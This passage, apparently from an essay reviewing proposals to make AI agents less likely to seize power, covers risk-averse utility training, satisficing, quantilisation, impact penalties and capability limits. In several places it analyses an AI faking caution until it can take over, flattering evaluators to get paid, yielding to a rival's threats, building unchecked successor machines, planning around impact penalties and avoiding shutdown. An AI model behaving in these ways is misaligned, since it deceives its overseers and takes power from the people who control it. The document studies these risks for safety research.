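Developers could write risk aversion into the documents that describe how an AI should behave, or train the AI on hypothetical choices. Forethought also suggests two methods that use real payments. In *Resource Lottery Training*, the AI chooses between options such as a certain $4 and a 50% chance of $10. Training rewards the choice that fits the target utility function, and the AI can then spend what it wins. In *Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, the AI is paid for its ordinary training tasks. A formula sets the pay so that the behaviour that earns the most reward also has the highest expected utility under the target function.

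The payments are real because an AI trained to care about meaningless points might also care about paperclips, and still want to take over the world to make them. But a developer can offer only small payments in training, and the AI would have to stay cautious when it could gain the whole world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with hypothetical sums. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then asked it about astronomically large stakes.

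| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Steering the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other small models, but they consider the results too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe. Even with the best methods, about three in ten choices were still unsafe, and an AI might need only one opportunity to rebel.

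Training an AI on a description of its character may carry over better to unfamiliar situations. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They gave the statements to one copy of a model, the teacher, and trained a second copy to imitate it without them. On the standard questions, two Gemma models learned to choose almost as their teachers did, while two Qwen models improved much less.

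The pattern changed when the researchers altered the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task or replacing exact probabilities with words like "likely". The best Qwen versions then made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the standard questions. With Gemma, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested whether it would take a worthwhile gamble. All four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards, which nobody had intended.

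Without such training, models may be becoming less risk-averse. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 about 9.3 and GPT-5.6 about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. If they do, newer models that maximise the expected amount would need a larger guaranteed share to give up a gamble on seizing more.

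### Large tasks, threats and faked caution

Some critics object that useful work often involves high stakes, so an AI that avoids risk might refuse to do things like lead an ambitious research project. Forethought answers that the AI needs to be cautious only about its own money. Hedge funds pay traders in ways that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money than they would with their own, and developers could do the same with AIs. Suppose a project could earn its owner up to $1 billion. If the AI gets about $60 when the project earns half a billion and $230 when it earns a billion, its utility rises in proportion to the owner's profit, so it is indifferent between a certain half billion for the owner and a 50% chance of a billion.

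A payment of this kind works only if the developer can measure the result. People may be unable to tell whether a plan for making a future AI safe is any good, and an AI that gets paid when they accept its plan has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. Forethought proposes paying a bonus later, once people can judge the work. If the payment were five years away, it would have to rise from $394 to about $633 for an AI that discounted at 10% a year, and to nearly $3,000 for one that discounted at 50%. The stronger preference for immediate rewards that Dhoot and colleagues found could therefore make this method more expensive. Critics also worry that the AI might flatter people to get its ordinary wage. The developer can reduce this temptation by paying the wage whether or not people accept the plan, as long as the AI does the work and isn't caught doing anything suspicious.

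Threats are harder to deal with because the proposed utility function falls steeply below zero. An outcome as bad for the AI as a debt of $1,000 has a utility of about −22,000, while no gain can raise the AI's utility above 1. An AI that started with nothing would turn down the whole universe if the offer came with more than a one in 22,000 chance of that outcome. A rival could exploit this by threatening the AI with an outcome it hates unless it helps the rival take over.

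Forethought argues that risk-averse AIs care almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. If the AI in the example got $394 after the catastrophe, its utility would rise from about −22,000 to about −430, which removes 98% of the harm. So it can protect itself by working for a developer who will still pay it after a catastrophe. Forethought estimates that an AI that is 90% confident it could get and use the money in a catastrophe would follow instructions that made the catastrophe up to ten times as likely.

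This reply works only if money is still useful after the catastrophe. If a rival threatened to make the thing the AI hates and then destroy the Earth, nobody would be left to pay the AI, and it would have nothing to buy. The AI could then value even a small reduction in the chance of this outcome more than any wage. The developer does have the advantage that it can watch the AI more closely than a rival can, and the AI may suspect that the threat is a test. The AI also has less reason to obey if it doubts that the rival could tell whether it had obeyed. These factors make the AI less likely to give in, but it still might.

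Bribes are much less of a problem. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developer will pay it $394 and a 50% chance that a rival will give it the universe, it chooses the developer's offer.

The most serious doubt is whether training would produce the right preferences at all. Suppose it produced the utility function

1 − e^(−0.01w) + w/10^12.

The last term is a weak open-ended goal, like the one added to the capped goal earlier. It adds only a ten-millionth to the utility of a $100,000 prize, so training would be unlikely to reveal it. But if taking over the universe were worth the equivalent of 10^30 dollars, the term would add 10^18, and the AI would attempt the takeover even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Questions about astronomical sums, like those Zhang and colleagues asked, could expose such a goal, but only if the model's answers matched what it would do.

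An AI with large ambitions could also fake caution until it had a good chance of taking over. Forethought admits that this would defeat the training, but argues that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it becomes capable of such deception. In an experiment that Forethought cites, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. Forethought also thinks the training doesn't have to be precise, because an AI with the wrong goal is still safe to deal with if it is risk-averse enough. These are good reasons to try the training, but an experiment with 32 examples of small gambles is little evidence of what an AI would do with a real chance of taking over. Critics also fear that caution might spread too far and leave AIs unwilling to make deals with people, and the overcautious Gemma model gives this worry some support.

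Even perfect training wouldn't restrain an AI that was more confident of winning than of being paid. Forethought accepts this and hopes to pay earlier, weaker AIs for safety research and for confessing unwanted goals. A failed rebellion may be more convincing evidence of danger than a confession, as some critics think, but an AI willing to gamble might also win.

### When the stronger agent always wins

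In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, which first appeared in 2017, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) considers agents that can take resources without any risk of defeat. He adapts Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's model of a "jungle", an economy without property rights in which any agent can take what it wants from a weaker one. In the original model, each agent can use only a limited amount, so the strongest takes that much and leaves the rest. A paperclip agent can use any amount, so once it is the strongest it takes everything. Because it is certain to beat weaker agents, it has no reason to accept a smaller share.

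Before an agent can seize everyone else's resources, it must become stronger than they are, which itself takes resources. Suppose the world has 100 units of steel and a paperclip-making agent owns 10. If turning 4 of them into weapons would make it strong enough, it gives up the paperclips it could have made from those 4 units and gains the other 90. If it needed 12 units, it wouldn't have enough steel, however much it stood to gain.

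Gans then supposes that an AI good at making paperclips isn't good at gaining power. To become strong, it has to create another AI that specialises in power. But this second AI would be stronger than the first and would have its own use for steel, so it could take the paperclip AI's steel along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI would face the same problem with the second AI that people face with AIs. If it can't control a more powerful AI, it does better not to create one, and the rest of the world keeps its steel.

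The strength of this reason depends on how likely the offspring is to turn against its parent. Suppose the offspring would certainly seize everything and use it for paperclips with probability q. If the parent already has a share s, it should create the offspring when q × u(1) exceeds u(s), which is the same comparison as before with q in place of p.

| Parent's share now | Loyalty needed if utility is s | Loyalty needed if utility is 1 − e^(−20s) |
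|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 86% |

A parent that values every paperclip equally and owns 1% of the world's steel would therefore refrain only if it were at least 99% sure of losing control. Gans's conclusion is more convincing for a parent whose utility levels off and that already has a decent share. Giving such an agent a share makes it less willing both to fight and to create a dangerous successor.

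The parent AI may also find its offspring easier to control than people find AI. People struggle to describe everything they value, but a paperclip AI could copy its own simple goal into its offspring, or add new skills to itself instead of creating offspring. Gans assumes that it can't do either reliably. That could be true, since an agent may be unable to prove that a more capable successor will keep its goal, but Gans's model does not show it.

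Rivals also weaken the argument. If there is a 90% chance that someone else will soon create a power-seeking AI that takes everything, the parent has only a 10% chance of keeping its share by holding back. With a 10% share and utility that levels off, it would then create its own offspring if the chance of loyalty were above about 9%, instead of 86%, assuming that its offspring would seize power before the rival AI did. The paperclip AI's restraint also doesn't protect anyone from people who deliberately build an AI to gain power, which Gans thought might be the greater danger.

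## Decision rules that aim at enough

Nearly every agent discussed so far has been a maximiser, whatever its goal. A designer could keep the goal and change how the agent chooses. For example, the agent might accept any plan that is good enough, or pick from plans a person might plausibly have tried.

An agent that takes less than it could is not necessarily following a rule that aims at enough. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, describes an agent that aims at the best but accepts less because of some competing consideration. He contrasts it with an agent that turns down a better option because a good enough one gets it what it really wants. An agent that builds fewer factories to avoid noise is of the first kind, and it would build more if the machinery were quieter. Tucker thinks that people who defend satisficing usually defend only this kind of compromise. A rule that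 aims at enough would have to stop the agent even when the next factory had no drawback.

### Accepting anything above a threshold

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1956 that living things adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general optimise. On his account, a creature with limited information and ability to calculate searches until it finds an option that meets its standard, then stops. Simon was describing creatures that could not do better, but AI researchers became interested in satisficing as a way to restrain more capable agents.

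In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) considers an agent that values every paperclip equally and accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 9. Once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, it is content and neither makes more nor keeps counting the ones it has. It therefore avoids the endless checking that Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips might do.

The satisficer's threshold applies to expected utility, so it differs from an agent whose utility is capped. A commenter on Armstrong's post gives the example of a plan with a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips. The plan's expected utility is 10, so the satisficer may accept it, although the plan will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent whose utility was capped at 9 paperclips would place almost no value on the same plan.

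Many plans usually pass the threshold, and the rule doesn't determine which one the agent picks. If the task is to bend nine pieces of wire, the agent could just bend them, or it could take over the steel industry first. Armstrong later concluded that this was the main problem with satisficers, because a designer who wants the agent to do the minimum has to build that in separately. The designer could have the agent choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, which would probably rule out taking over the steel industry. But the agent would then be optimising again, and it would conserve only the resources that the designer had counted.

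### Passing the test by building a maximiser

Armstrong's title comes from a further objection, which applies to a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. A maximiser with the same utility function would do at least as well as the satisficer, unless other agents punished it for being a maximiser. So if the satisficer has a complicated plan that passes the threshold, it can also pass by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser work out the details. This may be easier for a self-improving agent. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers unless someone programs them very carefully not to be.

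Several commenters doubted that a satisficer would "want" to become a maximiser. If its present plan is already good enough, it has no need to change, and Armstrong replies only that becoming a maximiser would be good enough too. That makes the change permissible, which is worrying if nothing else specifies the agent's behaviour, but the agent still has no reason to prefer the change. A satisficer might also avoid trying to take over the world because people would resist, and instead ask them for something modest that they would probably grant.

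One reader did find a case in which the satisficer has to rewrite itself. A game show contestant has a threshold of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9, or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, and her average would be exactly 9. She therefore has to turn herself into a maximiser before the toss to meet her threshold.

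She could also have passed by deciding at the start to refuse the 9 and sticking to it. So a satisficer that judges whole plans instead of single moves does not need to rewrite itself in this game, though it behaves as a maximiser would. In an easier game, where several plans passed, it could still choose any of them.

The satisficer could cause this kind of trouble without changing its own program. It could build a separate machine to gather resources, get its nine paperclips, and leave the machine running, since the threshold gives it no reason to switch the machine off.

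Armstrong also tried and failed to design an agent that would keep its expected utility above the threshold after reaching it. Once such an agent reached the threshold, it would blind itself or shut itself down, because an agent that receives no new information can never become less confident.

### Sampling from the best fraction

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper* (2015), presents the rule, called *quantilising*, as a precise form of satisficing. The agent needs a utility function, a fraction q, and a *base distribution*, which gives every plan a probability, such as the probability that a person in the agent's position would choose it. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility and, working down from the best, keeps plans until their base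 probabilities add up to q. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose the people who used to run the agent's ten factories would have chosen among five plans:

| Plan | Base probability | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 60% | 10,000 |
| Build an eleventh factory | 30% | 10,800 |
| Redesign the machines | 9% | 12,000 |
| Buy out a competitor | 0.9999% | 15,000 |
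| Seize the town's power station | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

A maximiser seizes the power station. With q at 1%, the quantiliser keeps only the last two plans, which together make up exactly 1% of the base distribution. It buys out the competitor 99.99% of the time and seizes the power station once in 10,000 times. With q at 10%, it also keeps the redesign, which it picks nine times out of ten, and the chance of a seizure falls to one in 100,000. The agent just imitates people when q is 100% and becomes a maximiser as q shrinks towards zero.

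The agent can never make a plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If p(a) is the base probability of plan a and P(a) is the probability that the quantiliser picks it, then P(a) is p(a)/q for the plans it keeps and zero for those it discards. (A plan on the borderline falls in between.) Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a would do, where harm is never negative. Multiplying each probability by the harm and adding up gives

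Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause. With q at 1%, the quantiliser has at most a one in 10,000 chance of committing a ruinous act that people would commit one time in a million, as in the power station example. It reaches this limit when it keeps every ruinous plan.

The proof works for any measure of harm, so the designer does not need to know in advance what might go wrong. A satisficer with a threshold of 15,000 paperclips could choose either the buyout or seizing the power station, and nothing limits how often it chooses the seizure. The quantiliser does have a limit on how often it seizes the power station, even though it ranks that option above everything else.

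If the agent may not raise any plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, it does best by its utility function when it raises the top plans by exactly that factor and drops the rest. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, splits what the designer wants into a part that the agent's utility function captures and a part that it leaves out. Lowering q moves the agent from pure imitation towards maximising, which improves results on the first part but weakens the guarantee on the second until none remains.

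Quantilising also answers the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser. MIRI explains that maximising is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilise. If people in the agent's position would hardly ever hand their decisions to a maximiser, the quantiliser will rarely do it either, even if it would get far more paperclips that way. The protection depends on how rarely those people would do it. If one engineer in a thousand would set a powerful optimiser to work on the problem, a quantiliser with q at 1% may do so one time in ten.

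### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee is weak unless ruinous plans are rare in the base distribution. A designer who gave every possible plan the same probability would have no reason to expect that. If one plan in a thousand were ruinous, the limit on the chance of choosing one would be 10% with q at 1%.

Human behaviour seems a safer source, but someone has to estimate it, and rare acts are the hardest to estimate. Suppose people would seize the power station once in a million times, but the agent's model of people gives a rate of once in 10,000. The quantiliser samples from the model, so the chance of a seizure can be as high as 1%. Observing a few thousand ordinary decisions would not reveal the mistake.

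A base distribution that excludes disastrous plans may also exclude very successful ones. If no person would think of a particular cure for cancer, its base probability is zero and no quantiliser will find it. If one person in a billion would think of it, q has to be near one in a billion before the agent is likely to choose it, and at that value the limit on harm is too loose to offer much protection. MIRI accepts that choosing less extraordinary plans reduces the benefits as well as the risks.

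Taylor found another weakness in cases where ordinary actions tend to go either very well or very badly. Suppose half of all ordinary plans do 1,000 units of good that the agent's utility function ignores, and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. If people can't tell the two kinds apart, the good and harm they do cancel out on average. But if the harmful plans also yield slightly more paperclips, a quantiliser with q at 1% picks only from those and does 1,000 units of harm every time. The limit still holds, because people already caused an average of 500 units of harm, but the quantiliser does none of the good that offset it.

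*Quantilization*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems fair, because a designer would need to know a lot about the base distribution to rely on a quantiliser.

### What repeated use does

If a quantiliser has a one in 10,000 chance of ruin per decision, it has about a 63% chance of at least one ruinous act over 10,000 separate decisions, against about 1% for the people it imitates. The original guarantee still holds, since the agent is less than 100 times as dangerous as they are, but few people would call it safe.

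The risk can be greater when harm comes from a combination of choices, each of which may look harmless alone. Suppose ruin requires three unusual steps, and people take each one once in a thousand times, independently of the others. They then take all three once in a billion times. A quantiliser that makes each choice separately, with q at 1%, may take each step up to 10% of the time, and so take all three once in a thousand times, a million times as often as people do. With n choices, the multiplier can reach (1/q)^n. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

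The agent can avoid this by choosing a plan for the whole series at once and quantilising only that choice. The three steps then have at most a one in ten million chance of occurring together. But the agent gets much less done. Suppose it faces 100 choices, and people make each one well half the time, so they average 50 good choices. An agent that quantilises each choice separately, with q at 1%, makes all 100 well, while one that samples once from the best 1% of complete plans averages about 63. A smaller q would raise that average but weaken the guarantee.

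### Penalties for changing too much

A designer can also let the agent maximise but subtract something for its effect on the world. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's thesis, introduces *attainable utility preservation*. The agent gets a reward for its assigned task and a penalty for changing its own ability to do a range of other tasks. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward for action a becomes

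R(a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|.

R(a) is the ordinary reward. Qᵢ(a) measures how well the agent could do at other task i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) measures how well it could do at that task if it did nothing at that moment. λ sets the weight of the penalty. The vertical bars take the absolute value of each change, so gaining ability is penalised as heavily as losing it.

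Suppose the other tasks are making nails and making wire, and the agent could score 50 at either if it did nothing. An eleventh factory would raise these scores to 60 and 54, an average change of 7. Seizing the power station would raise them to 90 and 94, an average change of 42. Demolishing the nail works for its steel would cut the score for nails to 10 and leave wire at 50, an average change of 20.

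| Action | Ordinary reward | Result with λ = 0.5 | Result with λ = 1 | Result with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build an eleventh factory | 8 | 4.5 | 1 | −6 |
| Demolish the nail works | 12 | 2 | −8 | −28 |
| Seize the power station | 30 | 9 | −12 | −54 |

When λ is 1, the agent builds the factory and does nothing else. At 0.5 it seizes the power station, and at 2 it does nothing. The designer must find a λ that allows the useful action but not the drastic one, and a bigger payoff would require a bigger λ.

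Turner does not expect the designer to know which other tasks matter. He hopes an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also keep its ability to pursue the right one, so that people can still correct a mistake in its instructions. In his example, a factory robot with a mistaken reward breaks expensive equipment before its designers can change the reward.

Turner tested the method in small grid worlds and then in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agents behaved conservatively and kept their options open, even when the other tasks were random reward functions with no information about what the designers wanted. In the complex environments, he reports, the method added little overhead and did not reduce performance on the intended task. These results were encouraging for simulated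 worlds of the kind researchers used before his 2022 thesis, but they are weak evidence about an agent that can plan around the penalty.

The thesis also recasts the problem as a game between a person and an AI that does not know its objective until the person reveals it later. Until then, the AI does best to stay in a position from which it could do well on any plausible objective. This explains why preserving options might be sensible even without an added penalty.

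A clever agent might still get round it. If it can seize the power station whenever it likes, its ability to make nails and wire is already high while it does nothing, so seizing the station barely changes that ability. The agent might also build another machine that gathers steel on its own. If the agent can't command that machine, the agent's own abilities hardly change, whatever the machine does to the rest of the world. Turner says his approach reduces an agent's impact but does not reliably prevent agents from seeking power.

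### Aiming at a set point

Living bodies keep their temperature and blood sugar near a certain level, which biologists call homeostasis. A designer could give an agent a goal of the same shape, in which too much is as bad as too little. This changes the goal and not the rule of choice. The agent that would throw away its 101st unit had a goal of this kind. If the target is 100 units of steel and the agent holds x, its utility might be

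−(x − 100)².

At 99 or 101 units the agent loses 1, at 90 or 110 it loses 100, and at zero or 200 it loses 10,000.

At its target this agent would refuse more steel, but it may have a use for other things. When the agent's stock is uncertain, its expected loss is

(average stock − 100)² + variance,

where the variance measures how widely the stock is likely to fluctuate. An agent that is equally likely to end up with 95 or 105 units has the right amount on average and still expects to lose 25. It therefore wants locks, spare parts and accurate scales.

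The gains from such safeguards shrink quickly. If each one halves the fluctuation, the first reduces the expected loss from 25 to 6.25, and the next three reduce it by a further 4.7, 1.2 and 0.3 or so. Even perfect control could reduce the loss by no more than 25, and an agent that loses 1 for every safeguard it installs will stop after three.

An agent with a quadratic penalty does little to correct small deviations from its target but will go to great lengths to prevent large ones. If there is a 1% chance that a thief will take all 100 units, the expected loss from theft is 100. The agent would accept being 10 units away from its target for certain to remove that risk. If the thief is sure to come and take everything, it would accept a loss of almost 10,000 to stop him.

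Satisficers have the same problem. In a LessWrong discussion, *defining a proper satisficer*, one commenter imagines a satisficer facing an agent that tries to minimise its utility. The satisficer does little while its threshold is safe, but "would use everything it has" to stop the opponent once that threshold is in danger. The proposer agrees that this should be avoided. He points out that people imagining a satisficer set its threshold according to what it can achieve and how hard that would be. He wants to automate that step, so that the agent would lower its standard when meeting it became too difficult. An opponent might then succeed more easily, but the agent would no longer use everything it has against every threat.

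A set point also restrains only the quantity it refers to. An agent with a target for steel may burn any amount of coal to protect its steel. The designer can add a target for coal and penalise the squared distance from each target, so that the agent turns first to whatever is furthest from its target and does not sacrifice everything to a single goal. If the agent is 10 units short of steel and 2 units short of coal, one more unit of steel reduces its loss by 19, from 100 to 81, while one more unit of coal reduces it by only 3. The agent still has no reason to look after anything that has no target.

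### Power without maximising

Turner's thesis gives a general reason to doubt that changing the decision rule is enough. It extends his theorems about optimal behaviour to decision rules he calls *parametrically retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice from any outcome to another.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running, and running lets it reach any of three other outcomes. Its goal ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, and all 24 rankings are equally likely. A maximiser shuts down only when that is the best outcome, which happens in a quarter of the rankings. A satisficer that accepts either of the top two outcomes and picks between them at random shuts down just as often, because shutting down is acceptable in half the rankings and the agent then picks it half the time. Even an agent that always chose the worst outcome would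 avoid shutdown three times out of four. All three agents tend to avoid shutdown because three of the four outcomes require them to keep running, even though none of their decision rules favours staying on. If there were 99 such outcomes instead of three, all these agents would avoid shutdown 99% of the time, in line with Turner's finding that the tendency grows with the power at stake.

A quantiliser can avoid this pattern because its base distribution can give the outcomes different probabilities. Suppose the people it imitates would shut down 97% of the time and choose each of the three other outcomes 1% of the time, and q is 10%. If the agent ranks shutdown first, it always shuts down. If it ranks shutdown last, the other outcomes fill only 3 of the 10 percentage points and shutdown fills the other 7, so it shuts down 70% of the time. Averaged over all the rankings, it shuts down 85%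 of the time. If the base distribution gave all four outcomes the same probability, the average would drop back to 25%.

Thorstad objected to Turner's theorem about maximisers that a designer could add harmless outcomes to the shutdown side. The same objection applies here. The result also doesn't cover a satisficer that settles ties by doing as little as possible. It therefore shows that sometimes taking second best is not enough to make an agent modest, but not that every alternative to maximising fails.

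### Limiting what the agent can do

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take the maximiser as given and ask how capable it can safely be. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes, however the agent brings them about. An objective that judges the actions themselves, as when an AI learns to copy people, is not consequentialist. (A quantiliser combines the two, since it scores outcomes but draws its plans from what people would do.)

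In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer has preferences too complicated to write down, and the agent maximises an imperfect substitute. They compare the results with two baselines. One is the best result the designer could expect from behaviour chosen with no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. The other is the result of an agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to those wishes. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two.

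An agent that acts at random can be safer than one that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal. Their example is a humanoid robot. With random settings, it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised some arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest. They make the same point about an agent that writes software for an electricity grid. If it makes random changes, it will probably cause a few minor problems at most, because even writing a change that the engineers accept takes skill.

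Marklund and colleagues argue that, under conditions like these, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed consequentialist objective will cause a catastrophe. To prevent it, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information, measured in bits, about what people want, whether by writing the objective by hand or by training it on people's choices. The only other way to avoid catastrophe under a fixed objective is to limit the agent's capability, and they prove that the right limit produces results that are valuable as well as safe.

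A simple search shows how a limit could do both. Suppose one plan in a million is ruinous but scores higher than any ordinary plan because it exploits a flaw in the objective. An agent that takes the highest-scoring of 100 random plans has about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing a ruinous one, and otherwise gets a plan that beats about 99% of ordinary plans. If it searches ten million, it will almost certainly choose a ruinous one. Examining n plans makes ruin at most n times as likely as picking one plan at random, so a limit of 100 gives the same protection as quantilising with q at 1%. The designer still has to know roughly how rare ruinous plans are, and an agent that searches every day will eventually find one.

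The case for limiting an agent's abilities depends heavily on the assumption that a capable agent with an arbitrary objective leaves the world far worse off than an incompetent one. That is plausible if the objective covers everything the agent might affect and resources are easy to get. But an agent that only wants 32 paperclips on a table at noon today could succeed in many ways, most of which leave the world much as it was. In Marklund and colleagues' model, an agent that rates several results equally breaks the tie with a fixed ordering that ignores effort and disruption. Like the satisficer that might take over the steel industry before bending nine pieces of wire, it has no reason to prefer a less disruptive method. If a designer could give it such a reason, the case for limiting its abilities would be weaker, at least for small tasks with a deadline.

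Whether the objective is fixed also matters. Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flawed objectives have been harmless, and that designers could usually correct the objective afterwards. Their argument concerns an agent capable enough to do irreversible damage before anyone can correct its objective. Limiting the agent's capability gives the designer time to find the flaw, but only while the limit stays in place.
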